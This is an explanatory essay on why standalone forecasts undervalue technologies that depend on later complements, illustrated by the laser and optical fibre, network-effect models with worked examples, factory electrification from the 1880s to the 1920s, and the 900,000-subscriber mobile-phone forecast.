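# Why forecasters underestimate technologies whose value comes from later ecosystems

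## How complements give a technology value that a forecast can miss

Some technologies, such as the laser, get most of their value from later inventions. Engineers built the first lasers around 1960, and over the next thirty years people used them in eye surgery, cloth cutting, compact disc players and office printers. The largest effect was on the telephone. A laser can send calls as pulses of light along an optical fibre, a thread of very pure glass, and this combination greatly increased the number of calls a cable could carry. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre cable carried 40,000 in 1988, and the cables that companies were laying in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

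In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg set these figures beside an episode at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The laboratory's patent lawyers at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser. Rosenberg quotes a 1968 article by Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in the invention. Townes recalled the lawyers explaining that light waves "had never been of any importance to communications", so the device had little bearing on the company's business.

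This was correct as a statement about the past. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, but only in a primitive form that could not handle telephone traffic. Its first significant use was in instruments for looking inside the stomach. Without usable fibre, the laser was of no use to a telephone company. The lawyers were not unusually slow, either. Rosenberg mentions a 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that he considers excellent but that does not discuss fibre at all.

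Fibre is a *complement* of the laser, meaning a product, invention or practice that makes another one more valuable when people use the two together. Complements need not be hardware. Those of an electric motor can include a new factory layout and a workforce that knows how to use it. Some technologies get most of their complements from outsiders. A *platform* is a technology on which outsiders build products for its users, as software firms do on personal computers and phones. The *ecosystem* of a technology is the whole set of its complements, with the people and firms that supply them. Its boundary is loose, and Kapoor and Klueter (2021), in *Unbundling and Managing Uncertainty Surrounding Emerging Technologies*, also include regulators, because driverless cars may need new safety-testing standards just as electric cars need charging points.

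A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention in those industries. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Forecasters make a *standalone forecast* when they value a technology with only the complements that exist at the time, as the Bell lawyers did. Such a forecast can be accurate about the device, its cost and its present customers and still greatly underestimate the technology's value.

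### Why a working invention is hard to judge

Rosenberg accepted that most attempts at innovation fail, but he wanted to know why people so often misjudge the inventions that work. Joseph Schumpeter, who made innovation a central subject in economics, had encouraged the view that the major uncertainties end once an entrepreneur brings an invention to market, and that imitators then have an easy time. Rosenberg thought that new uncertainties begin at that point, and that "ignorance" might be a better word for them because decision-makers have no useful probabilities. In a 1994 talk, covered in the Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, he identified at least five constraints on foresight, which the 1996 paper explains in detail.

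New technologies usually work poorly at first. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and had 18,000 vacuum tubes, and any machine that needs that many tubes to work at once will break down often. Rosenberg suggests that people who thought in the late 1940s that a handful of computers would satisfy world demand were not far wrong about computers like ENIAC. They failed to foresee the demand for one that was small, cheap, reliable and many thousands of times faster. Experts in the relevant science can make the same mistake. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing piston engines. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

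The laser needed a complement that was not yet available, optical fibre, and fibre itself kept improving. The transmission rate of new cable rose about twelvefold between AT&T's field trials in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Some complements take much longer to arrive than others. Cheap electricity from the 1880s led almost at once to an electrochemical industry, which used it to make aluminium, but the electric motor took much longer to become common. Sometimes the complement comes from a field that nobody would have thought to watch. Airlines save fuel by routing flights around high-altitude winds, and Rosenberg put the saving at probably well over a billion dollars a year. This routing requires both computers and weather satellites, which arrived many years after the first computers.

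The missing complement can also be very small. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), an article on invention for general readers, gives the example of aircraft landing gear. Designers in the 1930s knew that wheels folding into the wing would reduce drag, but the hydraulic cylinders that lifted the wheels leaked past their leather seals, and airlines paid for the maintenance. The rubber O-ring solved the problem in 1940. Its inventor, Niels Christensen, had developed it for car brakes and patented it in 1937, but found no manufacturer who wanted it until the wartime build-up of aircraft.

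A third difficulty is that people think about a new technology in terms of the system it will eventually replace. Americans in the 1830s and 1840s regarded railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground did not suit a canal. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company expected wireless telephony to serve mainly the places where nobody could string a wire. In each case the forecaster took the market to be the gaps in the old system, which are almost by definition small.

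Many inventions are also designed to solve a narrow problem and turn out to solve others. Thomas Newcomen and his successors designed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it as a pump. It later powered factories, then railways and ships, and later still electric generators. Drugs have similar histories. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s were prescribing them for more than twenty conditions, including gastrointestinal bleeding and alcoholism.

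The last constraint, which Rosenberg admits is less precise than the rest, is that somebody has to see what human need the new capability could meet. Guglielmo Marconi understood radio better than almost anyone, but he expected its customers to be shipping lines, navies and newspapers sending private messages from point to point. David Sarnoff, who lacked Marconi's technical training, saw that the same equipment could send music and news into every home. Howard Aiken, a Harvard pioneer of computing, said as late as 1956 that he would find it an amazing coincidence if a machine designed for differential equations also suited the billing of a department store. The need must also be worth paying to meet. Concorde, for example, was a technical success but lost British and French taxpayers billions.

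Rosenberg himself called all this "anecdotal", and he chose his cases for their eventual importance, which leaves out inventions that people overrated. His cases therefore illustrate how a forecast can be too low, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, replying to Rosenberg at the same conference, doubted that people had lacked imagination. He said that many writers in the 1950s had imagined the future in detail, but with routine space travel instead of small networked computers. On this view, forecasters imagine the wrong developments, and may underestimate one technology while overestimating another.

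### The arithmetic of complements

Let *x* stand for the quality of a technology and *y* for the quantity and quality of its complements. A simple formula for their joint value that allows the two to interact is

V = ax + by + cxy, with c > 0.

The term *ax* is the value of the technology alone, *by* is the value of the complements alone, and *cxy* is the value that appears only when people have both. One more unit of *x* adds *a* + *cy*, so an improvement in the technology is worth more when complements are plentiful. Likewise, an extra complement is worth more when the technology is good. For the laser in telephony, *a* was close to zero because a laser alone does not connect a call. In 1960 *y* was also close to zero, so *a* + *cy* was too, which leads to the lawyers' valuation.

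A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a, b and c all equal 1, and *x* and *y* both start at 1, so that V is 3. Over the next twenty years, both rise to 4. A forecaster who predicts the improvement in the technology perfectly but assumes the complements stay the same gets 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The true value is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24. In general, the forecast is too low by (b + cx) times the growth in *y*, where *x* is the future quality of the technology. Because this error grows as the technology improves, even a forecaster who is rightly optimistic about the technology can greatly underestimate its value.

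Some neighbours of a technology are substitutes for it, which makes *c* negative, and a forecaster who holds the surroundings fixed will then overstate its value. Rosenberg's example is communication satellites. Their prospects looked very good until the 1980s, when fibre cables, which had rescued the laser's place in telephony, took away much of the reason for having satellites. Under the formula, standalone forecasts are too low only for technologies whose complements go on to grow faster than their substitutes.

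### Why complements tend to be few and late

Somebody has to pay to invent each complement, so *y* does not grow by itself, although we have treated it that way so far. The decision to invent a complement depends on what that person expects from the technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) presents a model of this.

One sector of the economy, such as semiconductor manufacturing, makes the general-purpose technology and chooses how much to spend on improving it. Several application sectors buy the technology and build it into their own products, such as hearing aids or computers, and each chooses how much to spend on its own inventions. Better chips raise the return on inventing a new hearing aid, and better hearing aids sell more chips, which raises the return on improving the chip. Because of this link, which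 Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "innovational complementarity", each side's best level of spending rises with the other's. The economy settles where every sector is doing the best it can given what the others are doing.

That resting point has too little invention on both sides, for two reasons. First, the chip maker and its customers each pay the full cost of their own research, but part of the benefit goes to the other side, and an ordinary arm's-length sale does not compensate them for it. Second, the application sectors affect one another. When hearing aid makers invent something that sells more chips, the chip maker has reason to improve the chip, which also benefits computer makers. No application sector counts that gain to the others when it sets its budget.

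The formula above can show the size of the effect, again with invented numbers (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own model is more general). Let a and b equal 1 and c equal 0.5. One firm chooses *x* at a cost of x²/2, another chooses *y* at a cost of y²/2, and they split the joint value equally. Each firm then sets its level at half of (1 + 0.5 times the other's level), so both choose 2/3. A single owner who controlled both and kept all the value would choose 2 for each, three times as high. If c were zero, the firms would choose 1/2 and the single owner would choose 1, only twice as high. Sharing the value discourages invention in both cases, but the interaction widens the gap because each firm's low spending reduces the return on the other's.

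Forecasts are also part of the model. A chip designer has to guess what customers will build in five years, and the customers have to guess how good the chips will be. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that difficulty foreseeing the other side's progress slows everybody down, so that innovation comes "too little, too late". In other words, the firms that might create the complements are making standalone forecasts of their own.

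When too few complements are invented, a technology achieves less than it could have, which brings the outcome closer to what a cautious forecaster would have predicted. When complements arrive late, a forecast that considers the technology alone may be nearly right over five or ten years and badly wrong over thirty. According to Rosenberg, electric power in factories took about forty years to produce a measurable rise in productivity. Any judgement that a forecast was too low therefore needs to specify a date.

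### How users attract complements

On a platform, the supply of complements depends on the number of users. Economists have studied this relationship closely, beginning with the telephone. *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (Rohlfs, 1974) analysed a service that becomes more useful to each subscriber as others join. This is now called a direct network effect, because subscribers are paying to reach the other people on the network.

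Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished the benefit of contact with other users from a benefit that needs no such contact. People who buy a personal computer may not want to contact other owners, but they care how many there are because more machines in use lead to more software. Katz and Shapiro found the same pattern in video games, video recorders and record players. They found a related one in cars, where foreign makers sold less at first because buyers knew that few garages could service an unfamiliar model. In an *indirect network effect*, more users attract more complements, which attract more users.

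Church and Gandal (1992), in *Integration, Complementary Products and Variety*, describe one way that more users lead to more software. Hardware is worth nothing to a buyer without software. The cost of developing a software title does not depend on how many copies it sells, so a small number of users can support only a few titles. As the number of users grows, more titles can cover their development costs, and developers will write them if the market is open to newcomers. Each new title raises what a buyer will pay for the hardware, but by less than the one before. In their formula, the benefit of N titles is N raised to a power below one half. Taking one half for simplicity, the first hundred titles give a benefit of 10, and the second hundred add only about 4.

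Economists disagree about whether this loop is a market failure. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that direct and indirect effects differ in kind, and that writers such as Katz and Shapiro were wrong to model them alike. They were mainly concerned with welfare. If a new buyer merely makes software cheaper for others, the software sellers lose what the buyers gain, and the market has not failed. Church, Gandal and Krause replied in *Indirect Network Effects and Adoption Externalities* (2008) that a new buyer does confer a real benefit, which the buyer ignores, under three conditions: software has increasing returns to scale, anyone can enter the software business, and users value variety. Software for phones and computers seems to meet all three. The dispute matters for policy, but a forecaster can set most of it aside, because predicting sales requires knowing only whether the loop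 exists and how strong it is.

A brand's growing popularity does not always help its users. *Do Consumers Always Gain When More People Buy the Same Brand?* (Chou and Shy, 1990) models two computer makers whose customers have a fixed budget for hardware and software together. When tastes shift further towards the more popular brand, its maker raises the price. Buyers then have less left for software, fewer titles appear, and existing owners of that brand end up worse off. A platform's owner can therefore take the gains that complements would have brought.

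### A worked example

Suppose ten million people might buy a device that costs 150, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from 0 to 200. The quarter who value it at more than 150 will buy it, which is 2.5 million people. A careful survey before the launch would produce this forecast, and it would be correct for the device on its own.

Now let outsiders write apps. Each app adds 1 to everyone's valuation, and one app appears for every 100,000 users. The first 2.5 million users bring 25 apps. Everybody's valuation rises by 25, so people who valued the bare device at 125 or more now buy it, and there are 3.75 million of them. They bring the number of apps to about 37, which brings sales to nearly 4.4 million, and the rounds continue with smaller and smaller additions. The stopping point is easy to find. Valuations are spread so that 50,000 people sit at each unit of value, so each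 app adds 50,000 buyers, and each buyer accounts for one hundred-thousandth of an app. Half a new buyer therefore follows from every existing one:

N = 2.5 million + 0.5N, which gives N = 5 million.

At that point there are 50 apps, so people need to value the bare device at only 100 to buy it, and half the population does. Sales are double the forecast, even though the forecaster was right about the device, its price and the public's taste.

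In general, if N₀ is the number of people who would buy without any apps and *s* is the strength of the feedback (the number of further buyers that each buyer brings in the next round), sales settle at N = N₀/(1 − s), up to the size of the population. Based on Church and Gandal's account of software costs, "one app per 100,000 users" can be read to mean that a developer needs 100,000 users to cover the cost of writing an app. If apps become cheaper to write, developers need fewer users, and *s* rises.

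| Users needed to support one app | Feedback strength s | Sales at a price of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| No apps at all | 0 | 2.5 million |
| 200,000 | 0.25 | 3.3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 5 million |
| 71,000 | 0.7 | 8.3 million |
| 67,000 or fewer | 0.75 or more | 10 million (everyone) |

Sales are very sensitive near the bottom of the table. Between the third and fourth rows, the cost of supporting an app falls by less than a third, but sales rise by two thirds. A forecaster who includes indirect network effects can therefore still predict sales that are far too high or far too low by misjudging *s* slightly, and there is little to estimate *s* from before the launch. The example also assumes that every app adds the same amount of value, which keeps the feedback strong. In Katz and Shapiro's model, which has the same basic structure (valuations spread evenly, plus a term for the size of the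 network), the extra benefit shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and the feedback weakens with it.

A survey would miss part of the effect of price. At 210 nobody buys the device, because nobody values it above 200 without apps, and without users there are no apps. An observer could reasonably conclude that people do not want it. Even if all ten million people started out as users, with 100 apps available, only 4.5 million would think the device worth 210. Those users would support only enough apps to keep 1.75 million, and the number of users would continue falling to zero. Yet at 150 the same device sells five million. Below 200, each price cut of 1 adds 50,000 buyers directly, and 100,000 in total once the number of apps has grown.

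### When the same product can fail or succeed

When feedback is as weak as in the example, each price leads to one outcome. Rohlfs showed that communications services can behave much less predictably. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) works through his simplest case. Each person's willingness to pay equals a personal weight, spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplied by the fraction *f* of the population that already subscribes. At a price *p*, people want to subscribe if their weight exceeds p/f, so a stable network has to satisfy f = 1 − p/f. This quadratic equation has the solutions f = (1 ± √(1 − 4p))/2. A third outcome, in which nobody subscribes, is always possible.

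At a price of 0.2, the two solutions are about 28% and 72% of the population. If the service gets past 28%, it will grow to 72% without further help. If it stalls at 25%, people start to leave, the service becomes less useful to those who stay, and it shrinks to zero. The product, the price and people's tastes are the same in both cases. Forecasts of zero and 72% are therefore both consistent with everything measurable in advance, and the launch determines which is right. Above a price of 0.25, the only solution is zero, even though three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 for a service that everyone used.

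Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, extended this to other kinds of goods and looked for it in data. They define *critical mass* as the smallest network above zero that can sustain itself at any price. If a good is useless without other users, or if the first few users add a great deal of value, demand stays at zero until the cost falls to a threshold, then starts at a substantial size. A forecast extrapolated from sales before that point would therefore predict no sales.

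Economides and Himmelberg studied the American market for fax machines. In the early 1980s a machine cost more than $2,000, and in 1983 fewer than a million were in use. The price fell to about $500 by 1985 and about $250 by 1987, mainly because electronic components got cheaper. Demand had been growing at around 20% a year, but it more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988, and by 1991 more than ten million machines were in use. To separate the effect of price from that of the network, Economides and Himmelberg modeled who would buy at each price given the spread of American incomes. They estimated how fast the market would have grown with no network effect and attributed the remaining growth to the network. The approach is sensible, but it also attributes to the network anything else that made faxing more attractive in those years. The fax is also a case of direct network effects, with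 no outside developers involved. It does show how hard it can be to separate the effects of a falling price and a growing network in a single sales curve.

Buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model have to decide before they know how large each network will be. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. The same costs and tastes can therefore lead to several different outcomes, depending on what buyers expect. A well-known forecast could, in principle, shape those expectations and help bring about the outcome it predicts.

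### Four sources of shortfall

A forecast that turns out too low may have missed any of four things, and we can ask about each in any historical case.

- **Improvement of the technology itself.** Did the forecaster expect the device to get better? The National Academy's committee on the gas turbine did not, or at least not by enough.
- **Falling price.** Did the forecaster allow for the same device at a quarter of the cost, as happened to the fax machine in three years?
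- **New complements.** Did the value depend on things that other people had yet to invent, as the laser's value to telephone companies depended on fibre?
- **New uses.** Did people end up using the technology for something that the forecaster had not considered, as with the mine pump that became a locomotive?

Only the third is specifically about ecosystems, though the fourth often involves them, since a new use tends to need its own complement. If a forecast failed because the machine became ten times cheaper, that is evidence that people overlook falling prices, not ecosystems.

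It is often hard to tell whether a technology gained value from its own improvement or from a complement. Rosenberg attributes the low forecasts for the computer both to the failure to foresee how much the machine would improve and to the absence of the transistor, which he treats as a complementary invention. Both descriptions are fair. One workable rule is to count a part that the maker builds into the product as an improvement, and to call something a complement only if users or outsiders combine it with the product, although makers sometimes build in what outsiders began.

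The four sources also cannot be fully separated. In the earlier example with *x* and *y*, value rose from 3 to 24, a gain of 21. Improvement in the technology alone would have added 6, and growth in the complements alone would have added 6. The other 9 came from having both, and no method of accounting can assign it to one of them. A claim such as "complements explain 60% of the error" is therefore suspect unless the person making it explains how they split the joint part. The most informative cases are forecasts that got quality and price roughly right and were still too low, because the first two sources can then explain little of the error.

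## Electric power in factories, 1880s to 1920s

Electric motors entered American factories in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The surviving evidence of what people expected from electricity in the meantime is mainly remarks and sales promises, and the earliest were about light. UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity* records that in 1879 the House of Commons appointed a select committee to consider whether town councils should adopt electric lighting schemes and whether gas companies should be allowed to supply electric light. Neither question was about power for machinery, although the engineers who gave evidence may have expected more than Parliament asked about.

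Some early hopes were too high. According to Killingworth Hedges's *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, a British book of the late 1880s, investors had put £500,000 into the business, and the surviving companies were probably worth less than a tenth of that. Hedges expected the recovery to come from selling light from central stations. In the United States, Franklin Pope wrote in March 1888 that lighting wires could also supply a town's buildings with current for motors, at 8 to 10 cents per horsepower-hour, according to an article quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electrification Perspectives* (2017). The Edison company liked the idea because motors would run by day, when its generators had few lamps to power.

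*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history based on the technical journals of the time, gives the fullest account of what engineers thought. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell compared the costs of steam and electricity. Electricity, he found, was usually cheaper for a workshop that needed little power, while a large plant did better with its own steam engine unless it could bring in cheap power from a distance. He described electricity as a "means of transferring power from one point to another". Bell carefully assessed electricity on its own, and his forecast was right about the prices of 1891.

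Devine quotes no numerical forecast of how electric motors would affect factory output. The closest he quotes is a promise by equipment salesmen to cut coal bills by 20 to 60%.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a factory typically ran on one steam engine or water wheel. The engine or wheel turned *line shafts*, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to them. To start a machine, its operator engaged a clutch or moved a belt from a pulley that spun freely to one that drove the machine.

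The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. By various estimates, turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Belts between floors ran through holes that could spread a fire, so owners often enclosed the belts in expensive towers. A large plant could have thousands of oilers, which the machine operators had to fill every day.

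Factories first used electricity only to replace the engine. One or more large motors turned the existing shafts, an arrangement Devine calls electric line shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors in the basement ran on power from a dam upriver, and in 1895 one of them was driving 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheap water power from some distance away but kept the same system of shafts and belts on its working floors.

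During the 1890s some factories adopted *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A shop with no work could switch off its motor. A short shaft could point in any direction, so in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company could build a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very hard to reach with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. It also limited breakdowns to one shop and often reduced fire insurance premiums.

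The last stage was *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines because it required more total motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as a shared motor. Machines in a group rarely need full power at the same moment, so a shared motor can be sized for their average load plus a margin, while separate motors must each meet the peak demand of one machine.

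Once each machine had its own motor, the factory no longer needed shafts. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials didn't have to double back. With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could reach any part of the plant, and lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried shafting. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. Machines also ran at steadier speeds because there were no belts to slip under load, and a firm could extend its building without redesigning the power system.

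### Why a forecast based on energy had to be small

According to Devine, fuel or purchased electricity usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of producing a unit of output. At those shares, even free energy would have cut total costs by no more than 3%, so any forecast that counted only energy savings would have been low. If a salesman kept the most generous promise and cut the coal bill by 60%, a factory where energy was 3% of costs would save 0.6 × 3% = 1.8% of its total costs. A 20% saving in a factory where energy was 0.5% of costs would cut total costs by 0.1%.

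A broader calculation would have included the engine, the belts and the labour of maintaining them. Devine estimates that the whole cost of driving machinery was certainly less than a tenth of total costs, and probably nearer a twentieth. Even a forecaster who assumed that electricity would make mechanical power free would therefore have predicted a saving of only about 5%.

The gains from higher output were larger than the energy saving. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. To compare this with the energy saving, suppose materials are half the cost of a product and the factory's other costs stay fixed when output rises by 25%. If a unit cost 100 before, it now costs 50 for materials and 50/1.25 = 40 for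 everything else. The saving is 10%, more than five times the best case for energy. Crocker's reports came from firms that were pleased enough with the results to describe them at engineering meetings, so the average gain was probably smaller.

Specialists understood early that energy savings were a minor benefit of electric motors. Oberlin Smith, a member of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, argued in 1895 that a difference of 5, 10 or 20% in power use hardly mattered beside the other advantages. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, later said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Some buyers had acted on similar reasoning even before 1895. In 1893 a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose General Electric's plan for seventeen ceiling-mounted motors, the most expensive bid it received.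 The plan promised less dirt and, because the alternating-current motors did not spark, less risk of fire in air full of lint.

### David's account of the delay

Engineers may have known this by 1901, but the productivity figures were slow to reflect it. The economic historian Paul David made the delay well known in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Economists were then puzzling over Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

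*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an interactive summary of the article, sets out David's reasons. Scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked made no sense, so the first fully electric plants appeared in industries growing fast enough to need new buildings. Elsewhere, owners added motors to the old shafting and kept the old engines as spare capacity, so they used more capital for much the same output. The large savings required a new building, usually of one storey, and architects and engineers who knew how to design it, which they learned one site at a time. Economists now call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Productivity lags while firms pay for complements, then rises.

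David (2000) returned to the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* and gave more figures on how motors spread. The table combines these figures with Devine's, which include productivity indexes by the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of power capacity for driving factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
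|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, then rose by half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses a broader measure, *total factor productivity*, which compares output with labour and capital together. In manufacturing it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, a total of 76%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

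David also pointed out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let the new method cut costs by a fraction *g*, and let *D* be the share of output that already uses it. Average cost is then 1 − gD, and productivity grows at the rate

g × (rate of increase of D) / (1 − gD).

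If adoption follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve, *D* increases fastest at one half. The denominator continues to shrink after that, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, when *D* is about 53% if *g* is 0.2. American factories passed the halfway mark just before the surge, as the argument requires. David thought this was a good reason not to expect the largest gains early, but he warned against using the dynamo's timetable to predict the computer's.

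The delay also depended on complementary changes in machine tools and power supply, which factories did not control. Machine tools in 1901 generally had no place to attach a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models, but the engineer F. B. Duncan was still calling for a complete redesign, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it, which allowed small firms to use motors without building a power plant. Some utilities also provided expertise. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free.

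### How much of the surge was due to electricity

David and Wright argue that technology was only part of the explanation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 restricted it afterwards. Relative to other prices, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's moving assembly line was also spreading to other firms in those years. It worked well with electric motors but was a separate innovation. David and Wright conclude that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other.

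The statistical estimates allow for these other causes. According to the interactive summary, David's 1990 comparison of industries found that productivity growth sped up by about five percentage points a year, and that the spread of motors on the factory floor accounted for roughly half of that. This is a correlation, and industries that bought many motors may have been modernising in other ways too. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites David and a 2019 study by Bakker and colleagues as attributing between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

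Damron studied individual factories, which earlier work could rarely do because the census records had been destroyed. The study used North Carolina's published yearly reports on manufacturers to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Because well-managed mills may have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, Damron measured how each mill's productivity changed after it electrified, relative to mills that did not electrify. Electrification raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%.

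The study also tested explanations for the gain. Electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts, and they did not move to higher-quality cloth. They used more power and more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the improvement. Mills that ran on electricity alone gained much more than those that also kept steam or water power. Damron infers that the gain came from reorganising the factory floor. This fits Devine's account, but the reports do not describe layouts, so the inference rests on ruling out the explanations that could be measured. The comparison of fully and partly electrified mills also lacks the before-and-after control, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

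A gain of 9% is hard to reconcile with a surge of 76%. During the 1920s the electric share of drive capacity rose by 25 percentage points. If a quarter of manufacturing gained 9%, the total would rise by only about 2%. The low end of the range that Damron cites is a quarter of the surge, which is still around 15%. Part of the gap may come from the method. Damron counts a mill as electric whether it had group or unit drive, and comparing each mill before and after electrification leaves out mills that opened with electric power. The large gains must have come from new buildings, from further reorganisation in plants that already had motors, or from causes other than electricity.

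Damron also adds to David's explanation of the delay. Factories in other industries were more likely to use electricity if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, and beyond that distance the advantage disappeared. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or single owners, mainly because they had more capital. Some owners may therefore have understood the benefits but had no power line nearby or could not afford to convert.

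Jack Triplett raised another objection in 1998, arguing that computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that electricity's timetable was no guide to theirs. David replied with price data. By one estimate, the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, which David considered the matching stage, but then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The figures for the matching stage support Triplett. David's better argument is that the pace of adoption depended on how hard it was to change everything around the motor, including factory buildings, and cheaper electricity alone could not make those changes.

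### What the early forecasts missed

Motors improved a great deal. Before 1885 most delivered less than one horsepower, and the alternating-current motors that Westinghouse began selling in 1892 were cheaper, lighter and simpler than earlier ones. Anyone who judged electric drive by the motors of 1884 would have missed these improvements. But good motors were on sale for about thirty years before the surge, so their improvement cannot explain most of the later gain.

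At the rates David gives, the real price of power fell by more than three quarters between 1902 and 1920. This mattered mainly because many more factories could afford to adopt electricity. It did little directly to reduce the cost of their products, of which energy was a small part.

New uses played a part at the start, when companies that had built networks for lighting found they could also sell power. Within the factory, motors served the same purpose as the steam engine, apart from additions such as portable tools and small cranes.

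New complements best explain most of the value that an energy-based forecast left out. They included single-storey buildings, machines arranged in the order of the work, tools designed around their own motors, and utilities that could supply current to anyone. Like optical fibre, which Rosenberg described as a complement to the laser, they came mostly from people who did not make the original device. Their total value remains uncertain because higher wages and the assembly line arrived at almost the same time.

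Bell's 1891 view of electric drive was too narrow, but within about ten years Crocker and others were describing most of the gains that economists later measured. By then the common mistake was to expect these gains too soon. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors, yet in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes. David calls this mistake "technological presbyopia", in which enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead. Around 1920 the promises grew larger. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes national plans for huge, interconnected power systems, including Lenin's for Russia and a "Superpower" network for the north-eastern United States, whose supporters promised a revolution.

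## Mobile phone forecasts, 1980 to 2000

The most famous numerical forecast about mobile phones was that the United States would have only 900,000 subscribers by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, according to the historian Sheldon Hochheiser in IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine. RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008), a trade-press history, gives 97 million, which is probably a mid-year count. By either count, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 100.

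The forecast was about cellular phones. Earlier mobile phones relied on one powerful transmitter for a whole city. In New York, 2,000 subscribers shared twelve channels and typically waited half an hour to place a call. A cellular network divides the city into small cells, each with its own weak transmitter, so callers a few miles apart can use the same channel. Bell Labs had the idea in 1947, but the first modern American network did not open until October 1983, in Chicago.

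### Where the figure of 900,000 comes from

The earliest traceable mention of the forecast dates from August 1993, about ten years after it was supposedly made. AT&T was then returning to the cellular business, and the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* reported that an unnamed consultant's study predicting 900,000 subscribers had "apparently" persuaded the company's executives to play down cellular.

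Later accounts disagree about who made the forecast. Around 1994 the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia credited it to Bell Labs. Hochheiser credits the consulting firm McKinsey, working for AT&T in 1983. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* also credits McKinsey but gives the year as 1980. Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, mentions no consultant and says the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 in a document that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). None of these accounts gives the title of the document containing the forecast. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, a recent newsletter, presents the figure of 900,000, which was for the United States, as a forecast for the whole world.

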